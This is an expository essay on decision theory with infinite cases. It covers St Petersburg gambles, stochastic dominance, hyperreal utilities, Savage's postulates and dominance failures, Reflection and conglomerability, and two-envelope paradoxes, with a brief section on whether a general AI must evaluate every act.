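An agent could admit the St Petersburg gamble but refuse to compare any two gambles with infinite expectations. It would then have no preference between the original gamble and one that pays 1 unit more in every case, or between the original and one that doubles the probability of every good result. These comparisons are easy, so refusing to make them is a serious drawback.

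Ignoring very small probabilities makes the gamble finite, but it violates even the ordinary Independence axiom. Suppose an agent ignores any chance below one in a million. It prefers a 1/1,000 chance of saving a million lives to saving one life for certain. Now suppose that either plan has only a 1/5,000 chance of going ahead. The chance of saving a million lives falls to one in five million, which the agent ignores, while the chance of saving one life falls to 1/5,000, which it counts. Its preference reverses, although both plans became less likely by the same factor.

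A more moderate approach uses stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, gives the example of two tickets for a coin toss. One pays $1 for heads and the other pays $2 for tails. The tails ticket does worse if the coin lands heads, but it stochastically dominates the heads ticket because it has the same chance of paying at least $1 and a better chance of paying $2.

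Most theorists agree that one should never choose a stochastically dominated option. Tarsney proposes that every other option is permissible. Under this rule, an agent may decline the St Petersburg gamble in favour of a certain 1,000, since the certain option is more likely to deliver at least 1,000. On its own, the rule permits too much, such as choosing a 51% chance of saving ten lives over a 50% chance of saving a thousand.

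Tarsney's remedy relies on the agent's uncertainty about how much value the rest of the world contains. If this uncertainty is large enough, and extreme totals aren't too improbable, an option with a higher expected value can dominate one it otherwise wouldn't. Suppose the value elsewhere, measured in lives, follows a double-exponential distribution, which has a central peak and tails that shrink by a constant proportion per life. An even chance of saving three lives then dominates saving one for certain if the average distance from the centre is more than about 2.1 lives.

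If the chance of success is only one in a million, the average distance must be at least about a million lives, however many lives the gamble might save. This is because saving one life for certain reduces the probability of any very low total by a fraction of roughly one over the average distance, while the gamble can reduce it by at most a millionth. This condition separates ordinary risks from gambles on tiny probabilities without imposing a cut-off. The drawback is that an agent's obligations can depend on how uncertain it is about things it can't affect.

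Stochastic dominance also holds under infinite mixing, so Tarsney's rule satisfies the dominance assumption in the proof about G, but not the assumption about the prizes. Without background uncertainty, an even chance of nothing or the next prize never stochastically dominates the present prize, because the gamble is less likely to deliver at least as much as the present prize.

### Keeping unbounded utility

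Goodsell instead gives up the Countable Sure Thing Principle and keeps unbounded utility, the ordinary Sure-Thing Principle, stochastic dominance and the ability to compare any two gambles. The reason is a puzzle about two St Petersburg gambles on the same series of tosses. One counts from the first toss and the other from the second. They offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so they seem equally good. Suppose you learn that, starting from the second toss, it took three tosses to get heads. The gamble that counts from the second toss pays 8. The other pays 2 if the first toss was heads and 16 if it was tails, for an average of 9. Whatever number you learn, the average is higher by 1, so by the Countable Sure Thing Principle the gamble that counts from the first toss is better.

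To prove that the remaining principles are consistent, Goodsell starts with a ranking that truncates utilities at a limit t, so that any utility above t counts as t and any below −t counts as −t. One gamble is at least as good as another if its expectation after truncation is at least as high for every t beyond some point. This ranks the sweetened St Petersburg gamble above the ordinary one. For some pairs, which gamble has the higher expectation keeps changing as t grows, so Goodsell completes the ranking with a mathematical device called an ultrafilter.

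Outcomes can therefore be good without limit in a consistent theory that retains most of standard decision theory, but its followers can still end up like Lin. Most writers also take for granted that gambles with finite expected utility should be ranked by it. Goodsell proves that this rule is consistent with the theory but doesn't follow from it, and doubts that one should add it. For example, the gamble that pays n with probability 1/2ⁿ has an expected utility of 2, but the truncation ranking puts it below a sure payoff of 2 because its truncated expectation is always lower (1.75 if t is 3). The natural argument for adding the rule would require evaluating infinitely many parts of a gamble at once, as the Countable Sure Thing Principle does.

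### Infinite expected utilities

*Evaluating the Infinite* keeps expected utilities but allows them to be infinite. It uses the hyperreal numbers, which include the real numbers as well as infinite and infinitesimal ones. Each hyperreal is represented by an endless sequence of real numbers, and the sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents the infinite number ω. Two sequences represent the same number if they agree at a "large" set of positions. An ultrafilter specifies which sets are large. Any set that omits only finitely many positions is large, and for any set of positions, exactly one of that set and its complement is large. The overlap of two large sets is large, and so is any set that contains a large one.

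The value of an infinite sum is the hyperreal that its running totals represent. For 1 + 1 + 1 + …, the totals are 1, 2, 3, …, so the sum is ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … is 2ω. For the St Petersburg gamble, the sum takes the utility levels 1, 2, 3, … in order, each multiplied by its probability. Levels 2, 4, 8, … add 1 each, and the others add 0. The running totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …, which represent log₂ ω rounded down to a whole number. This is infinite but smaller than any fixed fraction of ω. A 50% chance of playing the gamble is worth half as much as playing it for certain, whereas in the usual arithmetic of ∞ both would be worth ∞.

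The result depends on the order of the sum. Adding the same contributions toss by toss, leaving out the zeros, gives ω. Some results also depend on the choice of ultrafilter. The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …. If the odd positions form a large set, the sum is ω/2 + 1/2, and if the even positions do, it is −ω/2. Nobody can specify a suitable ultrafilter completely, so the paper treats a comparison as settled only if it comes out the same under every ultrafilter.

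If the powers of 2 form a large set, the St Petersburg gamble ranks worse when it is sweetened by adding 1 to every prize, giving prizes of 3, 5, 9 and so on. Up to level 8, the sweetened prizes of 3 and 5 add 3/2 + 5/4 = 2.75, while the original prizes of 2, 4 and 8 add 3. The original is also ahead at levels 16, 32 and so on, and the sweetened gamble is ahead at all the levels in between. The paper acknowledges a related problem with doubling every prize, and suggests adding up the prizes by probability instead, from the worst result to the best. This would also put the sweetened gamble ahead.

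The method violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. According to that axiom, if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be an outcome worth ω, B the St Petersburg gamble, worth log₂ ω, and C nothing. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of A is worth ω divided by a trillion, which is far more than log₂ ω. Every positive chance of A is therefore better than B, and a zero chance is worse. According to the paper, it is reasonable either to give up the axiom or to allow infinitesimal probabilities. *Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio 2020) also uses infinitesimal probabilities, in a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for the surreal numbers, another system with infinite values. That version is limited to finitely many states, so it doesn't cover the St Petersburg gamble.

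Hyperreal values don't give the gamble a fair price either. They imply that an agent should be indifferent between a ticket and a certain outcome worth log₂ ω, rounded down. But an agent that trades that outcome for a ticket is certain to win only a finite prize and regret the trade. *Evaluating the Infinite* tentatively concludes that, in infinite cases, we must abandon the principle that a gamble is never worth more than every one of its possible outcomes.

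## If an act is better in every state, must it be preferred?

Adding 1 unit to every prize of the St Petersburg gamble makes it better in every state, but its expected utility is infinite either way. Even when all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an option can be better in every state without having a higher expected utility. Dominance here means doing better in every state of the world, whereas in Satan's Apple it means doing better whatever the agent's other choices are.

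### Drawing an integer at random

Suppose there are finitely many states, each with a positive probability, and one option has a higher utility than another in every state. The difference between their expected utilities is the average of the utility gaps in each state, weighted by probability. Because there are finitely many gaps, one of them is the smallest, and the average can't be lower than that. For example, if the gaps in three states are 5, 2 and 0.1, the better option's expected utility is higher by at least 0.1. An option that is better in only some states and equal in the rest still has the higher expected utility, because the states where it is better have positive probability.

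When there are infinitely many states, an act can be better in every state without having higher expected utility, because the differences can get arbitrarily close to 0. In de Finetti's lottery, every positive integer has the same chance of winning, which must be 0. Suppose one option pays 1/n units of utility if n wins, and another pays nothing. The first is better in every state. But the probability that the winning number is 1,000 or less is the sum of a thousand zeros, so the first option pays less than 1/1,000 with probability 1. Its expected utility is therefore at most 1/1,000. The same argument works for a million, a billion and so on, so its expected utility is 0, the same as the second option's.

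With 10 tickets in the lottery, the first option would be worth about 0.29. With 1,000 tickets it would be worth about 0.0075, and with a million about 0.000014. The first option is better in every finite version, but its advantage shrinks towards 0 as the number of tickets grows.

The example depends on the failure of countable additivity. For each positive whole number k, the payoff is below 1/k with probability 1, because only finitely many tickets pay 1/k or more and their total probability is 0. If the probabilities were countably additive, the payoff would, with probability 1, be below all these fractions at once. It would then have to be 0, which is impossible because no state has a payoff of 0.

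With countable additivity, the better option always has the higher expected utility, provided both expected utilities are finite. To prove this, sort the states by the gap between the two options' utilities: more than 1, from 1 down to 1/2, from 1/2 down to 1/3 and so on. These groups cover all the states, so their probabilities add up to 1 and at least one group has a positive probability. That group contributes a positive amount to the difference in expected utility, and no group contributes a negative amount.

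### Savage's theorem

Leonard Savage's theorem, one of the main arguments for maximising expected utility, leads to probabilities of this kind, which counts against the reply that a rational agent wouldn't have them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in a gamble as given, whereas Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), derived both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. Roughly, an agent considers rain likelier than snow if it would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it snows.

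Savage modeled each option as an act, a rule that assigns an outcome to every state. The agent must rank all such acts, including many that nobody could ever offer it. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) explains that an agent normally chooses from only a small subset of these acts, but that Savage thought it reasonable for a rational agent to be able to compare any two. The theorem's seven postulates use the idea of a null event, one whose outcomes never affect the agent's preferences. Null events turn out to be those with probability 0.

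| Postulate | What it requires, in rough terms |
|---|---|
| P1 | The agent can compare any two acts, and its ranking is transitive |
| P2 | Only the states in which two acts differ affect the choice between them |
| P3 | If one outcome is better than another, it is also better to receive it in any event that isn't null |
| P4 | Which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize |
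| P5 | The agent isn't indifferent between all acts |
| P6 | If the agent prefers one act to another, it can divide the states into finitely many events so small that substituting a given outcome on any one of them, in either act, doesn't change the preference |
| P7 | If an act is at least as good as every possible outcome of another act, it is at least as good as that act, and likewise for "at most as good" |

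An agent that satisfies all seven of Savage's postulates ranks acts by expected utility, with a bounded utility function and probabilities that need only be finitely additive. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), Savage first proved this from P1 to P6 for acts with finitely many outcomes, and P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many outcomes.

Without P7, an agent could treat acts with infinitely many outcomes differently from acts with finitely many. Suppose outcomes can be worth anything from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The agent adds a bonus to an act's expected utility, equal to the probability that its payoff is arbitrarily close to 1. An act with finitely many outcomes gets no bonus, because its best outcome falls short of 1 by a fixed amount. In the integer lottery, an act that pays 1 − 1/n has an expected utility of 1 and a bonus of 1, so the agent values it at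 2. A second act pays the same for even numbers and nothing for odd ones, so the agent values it at 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The agent prefers the second act to every possible outcome of the first, yet prefers the first act to the second, which P7 rules out.

*On rereading Savage* calls P7 "strong dominance", but P7's conclusion is only that one act is at least as good as another, so P7 doesn't require the agent to prefer the act that pays 1/n to the act that pays nothing.

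P6 requires the agent to be able to divide the states into events that are each as improbable as one likes. A single state can't be divided, so every state must have probability 0. If there are countably many states, countable additivity must therefore fail. If there are uncountably many, whether it must fail depends on which axioms of set theory one accepts. Savage cited a result of Stanisław Ulam as showing that no suitable countably additive probability covers all sets of real numbers. Liu (2020), in *Countable Additivity, Idealisation, and Conceptual Realism*, calls this inaccurate for this reason.

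Savage's postulates imply a limited form of strict dominance. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, show that, given P1, P3 is equivalent to a rule about finite partitions. Suppose that two acts each have a constant outcome within each member of a finite partition. If the first act's outcome is at least as good on every member, and better on at least one that isn't null, the agent must prefer the first act. One can't usefully extend this rule to individual states, because each state is null and so the rule would never apply.

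### Wakker's result

Wakker (1993) showed in *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance* that agents who satisfy Savage's postulates usually violate strict dominance. Violations occur if the possible utilities include a whole interval and the probabilities can, loosely speaking, be constructed. The agent never strictly prefers an act that is worse in every state, but it may be indifferent between that act and the better one. This can't happen if both acts have finitely many outcomes.

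*Clarification of some mathematical misunderstandings about Savage's foundations of statistics, 1954* (Wakker 1993) also describes such an agent. The states are the fractions greater than 0 and no greater than 1, and the probability of an interval is its length. Outcomes are numbers from 0 to 1, and the utility of each outcome is the number itself. This agent satisfies all of Savage's postulates. Since the fractions are countable, one can list them and define an act that pays 1/n if the nth fraction is the true state. The agent is indifferent between this act and one that pays 0 in every state.

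Stinchcombe (1997), in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*, calls this "not very much dominance", because for any positive amount, the agent assigns probability 1 to the advantage being smaller. But this advantage is in utility, and the advantage in money can be large. Suppose m dollars have a utility of m/(m + 1), which is bounded, as Savage's theorem requires. In the integer lottery, an act that pays n dollars in state n has an expected utility of 1. An act that pays a million dollars more in every state also has an expected utility of 1, so the agent is indifferent to the extra million.

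### The 2026 theorems

In 2026 Shuo Li published a more general result in the essay *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, with proofs by Li and Jingni Yang. The outcomes are the numbers in some interval, and higher numbers are better. Strict dominance requires an agent to prefer one act to another if the first is at least as good in every state and better throughout some non-null event.

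The theorem states that no preferences satisfy both strict dominance and Savage's seven postulates if there are countably infinitely many states. If there are uncountably many, the same conclusion follows from the axiom of constructibility, which admits only sets built up in stages by explicit definitions. The usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute this axiom.

The proof splits an event of positive probability into an infinite sequence of null events. With countably many states this is easy, because each state is null and together they make up the whole space. With uncountably many states, the proof shows that such a split exists unless there is an infinite set of a special, extremely large size, which the axiom of constructibility rules out.

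Suppose an event with probability 0.3 consists of pieces numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with probability 0. One act pays $50 in every state. Another pays 50 + 1/n dollars on piece n, so $51 on piece 1 and $50.50 on piece 2, and it pays $50 outside the event. The second act is better throughout the event. But the first thousand pieces together have probability 0, and on the others it adds less than a tenth of a cent. The same reasoning works for any finite number of pieces, so if utility doesn't jump just above $50, the gain in expected utility is smaller than any positive number and is therefore 0. If utility does jump there, the example works with some other amount, since an increasing utility function has at most countably many jumps.

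Wakker and Stinchcombe gave particular examples, whereas Li's theorem covers every agent that satisfies the postulates in this setting. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, a conference paper that presents the same construction, stresses that the result is conditional. One can block it, for example, by restricting the states, acts or outcomes, or by requiring countable additivity. If there are only finitely many possible outcomes, there is a smallest improvement in utility, so the finite proof works again.

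Li also wrote in a comment that such an agent is open to a simple Dutch book. The essay makes the weaker claim that the failure is not itself a money pump and that exploiting it would take further assumptions about trade. Wakker's paper shows what these assumptions might be. Suppose an agent in the integer lottery holds an act that pays 1/n and is indifferent between it and one that pays 1/(n + 1). If the agent accepts trades to which it is indifferent, it may swap the first act for the second and be certain to end up worse off.

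Unlike McGee's book, this one needs only a single trade, but the agent has no positive reason to accept it. If the bookmaker offers 0.001 to persuade the agent, the agent loses only if the number is 31 or less, and gains in every other state. Satan's bets against Gabriel guarantee a loss even though Gabriel strictly prefers to make each one, but there are infinitely many of them. A money pump that Stinchcombe takes from Seidenfeld and Schervish needs only two trades, both of which the agent strictly prefers to make. It exploits an agent whose probabilities are neither countably additive nor conglomerable. One act is worth 35 for certain. The other is worth 60 or 0 with equal chances, which averages 30, but given any member of a certain infinite partition, the chance of 60 is 2/3 and the average is 40. An agent that holds the second act will pay 1 to swap it for the first. Whichever member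 of the partition it then learns is true, it will pay another 1 to swap back, so it ends up with the second act again and 2 less.

### Requiring countable additivity

Wakker explains in his second paper that Savage's reasoning still works if only some sets of states count as events, provided that the collection of events includes the complement of each event and the union of any sequence of events. In 1964 Villegas added a condition that makes the probabilities countably additive. If a sequence of events grows towards a limit, and no event in the sequence is likelier than a given event B, then the limit can't be likelier than B either. In the integer lottery, drawing a number up to 10, up to 100 or up to 1,000 is no likelier than an impossible event, so by this condition drawing any number at all would also be no likelier than an impossible event.

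This repair rules out giving every integer the same probability. Liu doubts that this is much of a loss, since few people would have thought that a prime number with over 23 million digits, which nobody had identified before 2017, was as likely to be chosen as 1,729. When there are uncountably many states, the repair also leaves some sets of states without a probability, so it excludes acts that depend on those sets. Stinchcombe points out that an agent can still change an act's outcome in any single state, although the restriction rules out some overall patterns of outcomes.

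Stinchcombe prefers to add states. In the integer lottery, one can add ideal states that lie beyond every integer and assign all the probability to them. Both acts pay 0 in these states, so the act that pays 1/n is better only on an event with probability 0, and dominance no longer requires the agent to prefer it. De Finetti objected to adding "fictitious" entities to make probabilities add up. Stinchcombe replies that the new states are better thought of as initially unobserved, but concedes that some sets of them have no probability.

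### Breaking ties by dominance

An agent could instead keep every act and rank them by expected utility, but prefer the dominant act when two expected utilities are equal. This rule violates P6. Suppose the agent prefers the act that pays 1/n to the act that pays nothing. In any division of the states into finitely many events, at least one event has positive probability. If the act that pays nothing is changed to pay 1 on that event, its expected utility becomes positive and the agent prefers it instead.

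The agent must also decide what to do about ties in which neither act dominates. Suppose that in state n one act pays 1/n, a second pays 1.1/n, and a third pays 2/n if n is even and 0.5/n if n is odd. All three have an expected utility of 0. The second dominates the first, but the third neither dominates nor is dominated by either of the others. If the agent is indifferent between the third act and each of the others, its preferences violate P1, because it prefers the second to the first. It must therefore leave some acts unranked or adopt a further rule for ties.

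Pruss's *Strict Dominance and Symmetry* shows that any rule requiring agents to prefer an act that is better in every state conflicts with symmetry in some cases. Suppose a lottery has one ticket for every integer, all equally likely, and an act pays n/(1 + |n|) if ticket n is drawn. This payoff increases with n, so renumbering each ticket one higher gives an act that pays more in every state. Dominance therefore favours the renumbered act, although the two acts differ only in how the equally likely tickets are labelled.

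Pruss constructs a similar case for a fair spinner, which has ordinary, countably additive probabilities. He chooses an angle that is an irrational number of degrees and groups together points that can be reached from each other by repeated turns of that angle. He then picks a base point in each group and lets the payoff rise with the number of turns from it, counting backward turns as negative. Turning the spinner once more by this angle before reading the result raises the payoff wherever it lands. The payoffs are bounded, but choosing the base points requires the axiom of choice, and nobody could check how many turns separate a given point from its base. Pruss suggests that dominance should apply only to wagers that someone could implement.

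### Must a general AI evaluate every act?

Li relates the theorem to the argument that a coherent AI system would maximise expected utility and so avoid dominated choices. Li argues that Savage's postulates alone can't justify the claim about dominated choices, but doesn't conclude that maximising expected utility is wrong, and calls the implications for AI alignment speculative.

One commenter on the essay preferred countable additivity and thought that leaving some sets without probabilities was a minor drawback. Li replied that an artificial general intelligence should, by definition, be able to evaluate all acts, which is a reason to keep Savage's unrestricted collection. Li added that it is unknown whether an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility could both evaluate every act and respect strict dominance.

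Li's argument is not a strong reason to give up countable additivity. If there are infinitely many states, there are uncountably many acts, but a computer can describe only countably many of them. An AI system would lose little if it couldn't evaluate Pruss's spinner wager, since nobody could work out what the wager should pay.

If there are only countably many states, the system can have countable additivity without excluding any acts. For example, if the states are the positive integers, it can give them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Every set of states then has a probability, and with bounded utility every act has a finite expected utility. The act that pays 1/n in state n is worth about 0.69, and strict dominance holds. The system violates only P6, because it can't divide the state with probability 1/2. Savage needed P6 to derive unique probabilities from preferences. But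 P6 is hard to defend as a requirement of rationality, since any agent that recognises only finitely many states also violates it.

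## Should an agent trust the beliefs it will have after learning more?

An agent that gives every integer the same probability can be indifferent to an advantage it is certain to receive. It can also know, before it sees any evidence, which way the evidence will move its beliefs. This conflicts with the Reflection Principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Weisberg's *Varieties of Bayesianism* introduces the principle with a bettor at a racetrack. If you are sure that by the time your horse rounds the final bend you will expect it to lose, it would be odd to be confident now that it will win.

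In its original form, the principle requires your current credence in a proposition, conditional on your credence in it at some later time being x, to be x. Your current credence should therefore equal the expected value of your future credence. The principle concerns degrees of belief, and an agent's trust in its own proofs is a separate problem.

### Reflection in the finite case

Suppose you will learn which member of a finite partition is true, and you update by conditionalisation, so that your new credence in any proposition is your old credence in it conditional on what you have learned. For example, you will find out before a race whether the track is wet or dry. You think it is wet with probability 0.3, and that your horse will win with probability 0.1 on a wet track and 0.4 on a dry one. By the law of total probability, your present credence that it will win is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 ×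 0.4 = 0.31. Your expected future credence is the same sum, because that credence will be 0.1 with probability 0.3 and 0.4 with probability 0.7.

The original form follows similarly. If you group the members of the partition that would bring your credence to x, your credence given that one of them is true is an average of numbers that all equal x, so it also equals x.

Weisberg points out that this derivation assumes you expect to update by conditionalisation, know your present conditional credences, and expect your evidence to form a partition. People often don't meet these conditions. If you know that tonight you will be drunk and confident that you can drive, you shouldn't now be confident that you will be able to. Nor should you adopt the opinions of a later self who has forgotten what you now know. For such reasons, Weisberg reports, philosophers almost universally reject the principle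 as a general requirement. These objections all involve some defect in the later self, but in infinite cases the principle can fail even for an agent that forgets nothing and always conditionalises.

### Free information in the finite case

I. J. Good proved a related result about decisions in 1967. Suppose an agent has finitely many options and can first make an observation with finitely many possible results. Observing doesn't itself reduce the agent's utility or alter the options or their outcomes. If the agent is certain that it will conditionalise and then maximise expected utility, observing first has at least as high an expected utility as choosing immediately. Its expected utility is higher unless one option would be best after every result with positive probability. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of Good's result in an unpublished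 note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

Suppose the walker from the umbrella example can hear a free forecast before deciding. Taking the umbrella is worth 5, and leaving it is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. The forecast is equally likely to be bad, which would raise the probability of rain from 0.6 to 0.9, or good, which would lower it to 0.3. The walker would take the umbrella after a bad forecast, which is worth 5, and leave it after a good one, which has an expected value of 7. Listening first therefore has an expected value of 6, while the best immediate choice is worth 5.

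The proof uses the fact that each option's expected utility is a weighted average of its expected utilities given the possible results. An agent that chooses now must use the same option in every term. If it observes first, it can use the best option for each result, so every term is at least as high.

The theorem can also fail in finite cases if the agent isn't sure how it will update. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that there are good reasons to be unsure, and that an agent who is unsure can be rationally required to reject free and relevant information. In the infinite cases below, however, the agent is certain that it will conditionalise.

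### A credence that is sure to fall

The archangel Gabriel, whom Satan exploited with bets on a random integer, thinks God is equally likely to choose any of the planets 1, 2, 3 and so on. His credence that God will choose an odd-numbered planet is 1/2. Arntzenius and colleagues divide the numbers into the sets {1, 2, 4}, {3, 6, 8}, {5, 10, 12} and so on, each with one odd number and two even ones. Every number belongs to exactly one set. Gabriel already knows that if he learns which set contains the chosen planet, his credence in an odd number will be 1/3, because the set's three members will still be equally likely.

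Gabriel's credence isn't conglomerable in this partition, because 1/2 lies outside the range of its values conditional on the members, which are all 1/3. Gabriel also violates General Reflection, a weaker principle that van Fraassen proposed later, which requires only that one's present credence lie between the lowest and highest credences one foresees having.

Gabriel can also determine his later credence by choosing which question to ask. If he divides the numbers into sets of five with one odd number in each, such as {1, 2, 4, 6, 8} and {3, 10, 12, 14, 16}, the answer will bring his credence to 1/5. Sets such as {1, 3, 2} and {5, 7, 4} would raise it to 2/3. A suitable partition exists for every fraction between 0 and 1.

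With finitely many planets this is impossible. If there are 12, the first three sets use up all six even numbers but only three of the odd ones, leaving 7, 9 and 11. The probability of an odd number is 1/3 given one of the three sets and 1 given the leftovers, and the weighted average is 9/12 × 1/3 + 3/12 × 1 = 1/2. With 12 million planets, 3 million odd numbers are left over, still a quarter of the total. With infinitely many planets, nothing is left over, because there are always more even numbers to put with the odd ones.

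*Trust in Bayes* gives another example, from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Someone picks a cell at random from an array, where i is the cell's column number and j its row number. In an array 5 cells wide and 7 tall, i is less than j in 20 of the 35 cells, so the probability that i is less than j is 4/7. If the array is infinite in both directions, each row contains only finitely many cells where i is less than j, so the probability is 0 given any row. Each column contains only finitely many cells where i isn't less than j, so the probability is 1 given any column.

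Jaynes held that such results come from assuming an infinite set instead of reaching it as the limit of finite ones. The limit depends on how the array grows. If the array is always square, the probability approaches 1/2, and if it is always ten times as tall as it is wide, the probability approaches 0.95. Similarly, in Gabriel's case, the proportion of odd numbers among the numbers from 1 to n approaches 1/2, but among the members of the first n of his three-number sets it is always 1/3. On this view, "every planet is equally likely" doesn't yet determine the probability of an odd number. That removes the conflict, but it also means that the fairness of the choice determines much less than Gabriel supposed.

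### Reasoning to a foregone conclusion

The trouble can also arise when every possible piece of evidence has an ordinary positive probability, unlike Gabriel's sets, each of which has a probability of 0 or an infinitesimal one. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and then draws a positive integer. After heads, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After tails, all numbers are equally likely. You will hear the number but not the result of the toss.

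The number 5 has probability 1/32 after heads and 0 after tails, so its overall probability is 1/64. If you hear it, you must conclude that the coin landed heads. You would conclude the same from any other number, so your credence in heads, which is 1/2 now, will certainly be 1 later. The law of total probability fails here because the probabilities of the individual numbers, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, add up to only 1/2. The other 1/2 is the probability of tails, which adds nothing to the probability of any individual number.

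In *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (1996), Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld gave conditions under which nobody can design an experiment that is certain to raise the probability of a chosen hypothesis. They then showed that someone whose probabilities are finitely but not countably additive can sometimes design such an experiment, and that such a person might pay not to see the result of a free experiment.

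In the coin example, suppose that after hearing the number you may take a bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $10 on tails. The bet is now worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.50 dollars, so you would decline it. But you know that you will accept it after hearing the number, because you will then be certain of heads. You should therefore be willing to pay up to $4.50 to avoid hearing the number. Good's proof fails at its first step because the bet is worth $1 given any number, so its present value isn't an average of its values given the possible results. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), the same three statisticians proved that someone with countably additive probabilities would never pay to avoid cost-free data, provided the usual expectations exist.

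*Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2021) uses a foregone conclusion to argue against hypotheses about physical chance that aren't countably additive. Suppose one hypothesis gives the possible results of an experiment chances of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and so on. These add up to 0.8, although some result is certain to occur. A rival hypothesis gives the same results chances of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which add up to 1. The rival gives every result a chance 1.25 times as high, so if you start with a credence of 1/2 in each hypothesis, your credence in the first will fall to 4/9 after one trial, whatever the result. The paper concludes that scientists are justified in ruling out such hypotheses in advance. A defender could answer that the experiment doesn't really test the first hypothesis, because it would count against that hypothesis even if it were true. But they must then explain why someone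 who takes both hypotheses seriously shouldn't update on the result in the ordinary way.

### The dartboard

Countable additivity prevents all these failures. It makes an event's probability equal to the sum of the contributions from the members of a countable partition. Members with probability 0 contribute nothing, and the probabilities of the others add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the conditional probabilities and can't lie outside their range. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) proves this as a lemma for partitions whose members all have positive probability. Conversely, *What is the plausibility of probability?* (2015) cites a proof that real-valued probabilities must be countably additive if they are conglomerable.

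Countable additivity doesn't help with uncountable partitions. In an example from Arntzenius and colleagues, Gretel throws a dart at a square board and is equally likely to hit any part of it, so her credence that the dart is in the left third is 1/3. That third consists of uncountably many vertical lines, as many as there are points in the rest of the board. We can therefore pair each line with one point from the rest, so that every point on the board belongs to exactly one pair. If Gretel learns that the dart hit a certain line or the point paired with it, she will be almost certain that it hit the line, which contains infinitely many points. Whichever pair she learns about, her credence that the dart is in the left third will rise from 1/3 to nearly 1.

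There are uncountably many of these pairs, each with probability 0, so countable additivity doesn't let us add up their contributions. No stronger additivity rule could help, because adding up the zero probabilities of all the points would imply that the dart never hits the board. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) reports a general result by Seidenfeld and others. Under a few further assumptions, if additivity fails for infinite collections of a given size, conglomerability fails in some partition of at most that size.

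Gretel's credences can fail to be conglomerable even if her distribution isn't perfectly even. Arntzenius and colleagues prove that they fail in some partition if, for every point and every vertical line, she is less than 99.9% sure that the dart hit the point, given that it hit the point or the line.

She can also be exploited. Suppose her credence in some region is 1/3 but will certainly rise to 2/3. Before she learns anything, she accepts a bet that loses $3 if the dart is in the region and wins $2 if it isn't. Afterwards she accepts a bet that wins $2 if it is in the region and loses $3 if it isn't. Each bet is worth about 33 cents when she accepts it, but together they lose $1 wherever the dart landed. We can't excuse her by saying that infinitely many favourable bets needn't be favourable together, because she makes only two. Arntzenius and colleagues instead treat her, like Eve, as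 a rational person who needs to bind herself, in this case to declining the second bet.

A square dartboard extends Jaynes's array to the continuum. The axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis together imply that the numbers from 0 to 1 can be put in an order in which only countably many come before any given number. Colour the point (x, y) black if x comes before y in this order, and white otherwise. Every horizontal line then has only countably many black points, and every vertical line only countably many white ones. Hansel learns which vertical line the dart hit and bets on black, while Gretel learns which horizontal line it hit and bets on white. Each stands to win $1 or lose $2, and both are almost certain of winning. But exactly one of them loses on every throw, so together they always lose $1.

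### Two tickets to paradise

Preferences can shift just as predictably as credences, even if every probability is positive and countably additive. Arntzenius and colleagues show this with the philosopher John Broome's version of the two-envelope problem. Lottery ticket A is worth $1, $2, $4, $8 or some higher power of 2. If A is worth $1, ticket B is worth $2. Otherwise, B is worth twice as much as A with probability 3/7 and half as much with probability 4/7. Each dollar counts as one unit of utility.

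| Value of A | Probability | Possible values of B | Average value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1/8 | $2 | $2.00 |
| $2 | 7/32 | $1 or $4 | $2.29 |
| $4 | 21/128 | $2 or $8 | $4.57 |
| $8 | 63/512 | $4 or $16 | $9.14 |

Whatever A turns out to be worth, B is worth more on average, so an agent that learns the value of A will pay a cent to have B instead. But the tickets are symmetrical. The probability that A is worth $1 and B $2 is 1/8, and so is the probability that A is worth $2 and B $1. For $2 and $4, the probability is 3/32 either way, and so on. An agent that learns the value of B will therefore pay a cent to have A instead. The agent will prefer whichever ticket's value it hasn't learned, so it can choose its preference if it can choose which value to learn.

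This violates what Arntzenius and colleagues call the Preference Reflection Principle, under which the value an agent now places on an option should match the value it expects to place on it later. The tickets offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so the agent seems to have no reason to prefer either before learning anything. If it is indifferent between them and holds A, it should therefore pay up to a cent not to learn what A is worth, because it foresees that it would waste a cent on switching.

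The reversal comes from regrouping an infinite sum. Grouping the possibilities by the value of A gives an expected gain from switching to B of 1/8 + 1/16 + 3/32 + 9/64 + …, with every term positive. Grouping them by the value of B makes every term negative, and pairing each possibility with the one in which A and B swap values makes every total 0. The conflict disappears when $8 is the highest possible prize. If A is worth $8, B must then be worth $4, and the expected loss in this case is 9/32 (before rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1), which cancels the gains of 1/8, 1/16 and 3/32 in the other cases.

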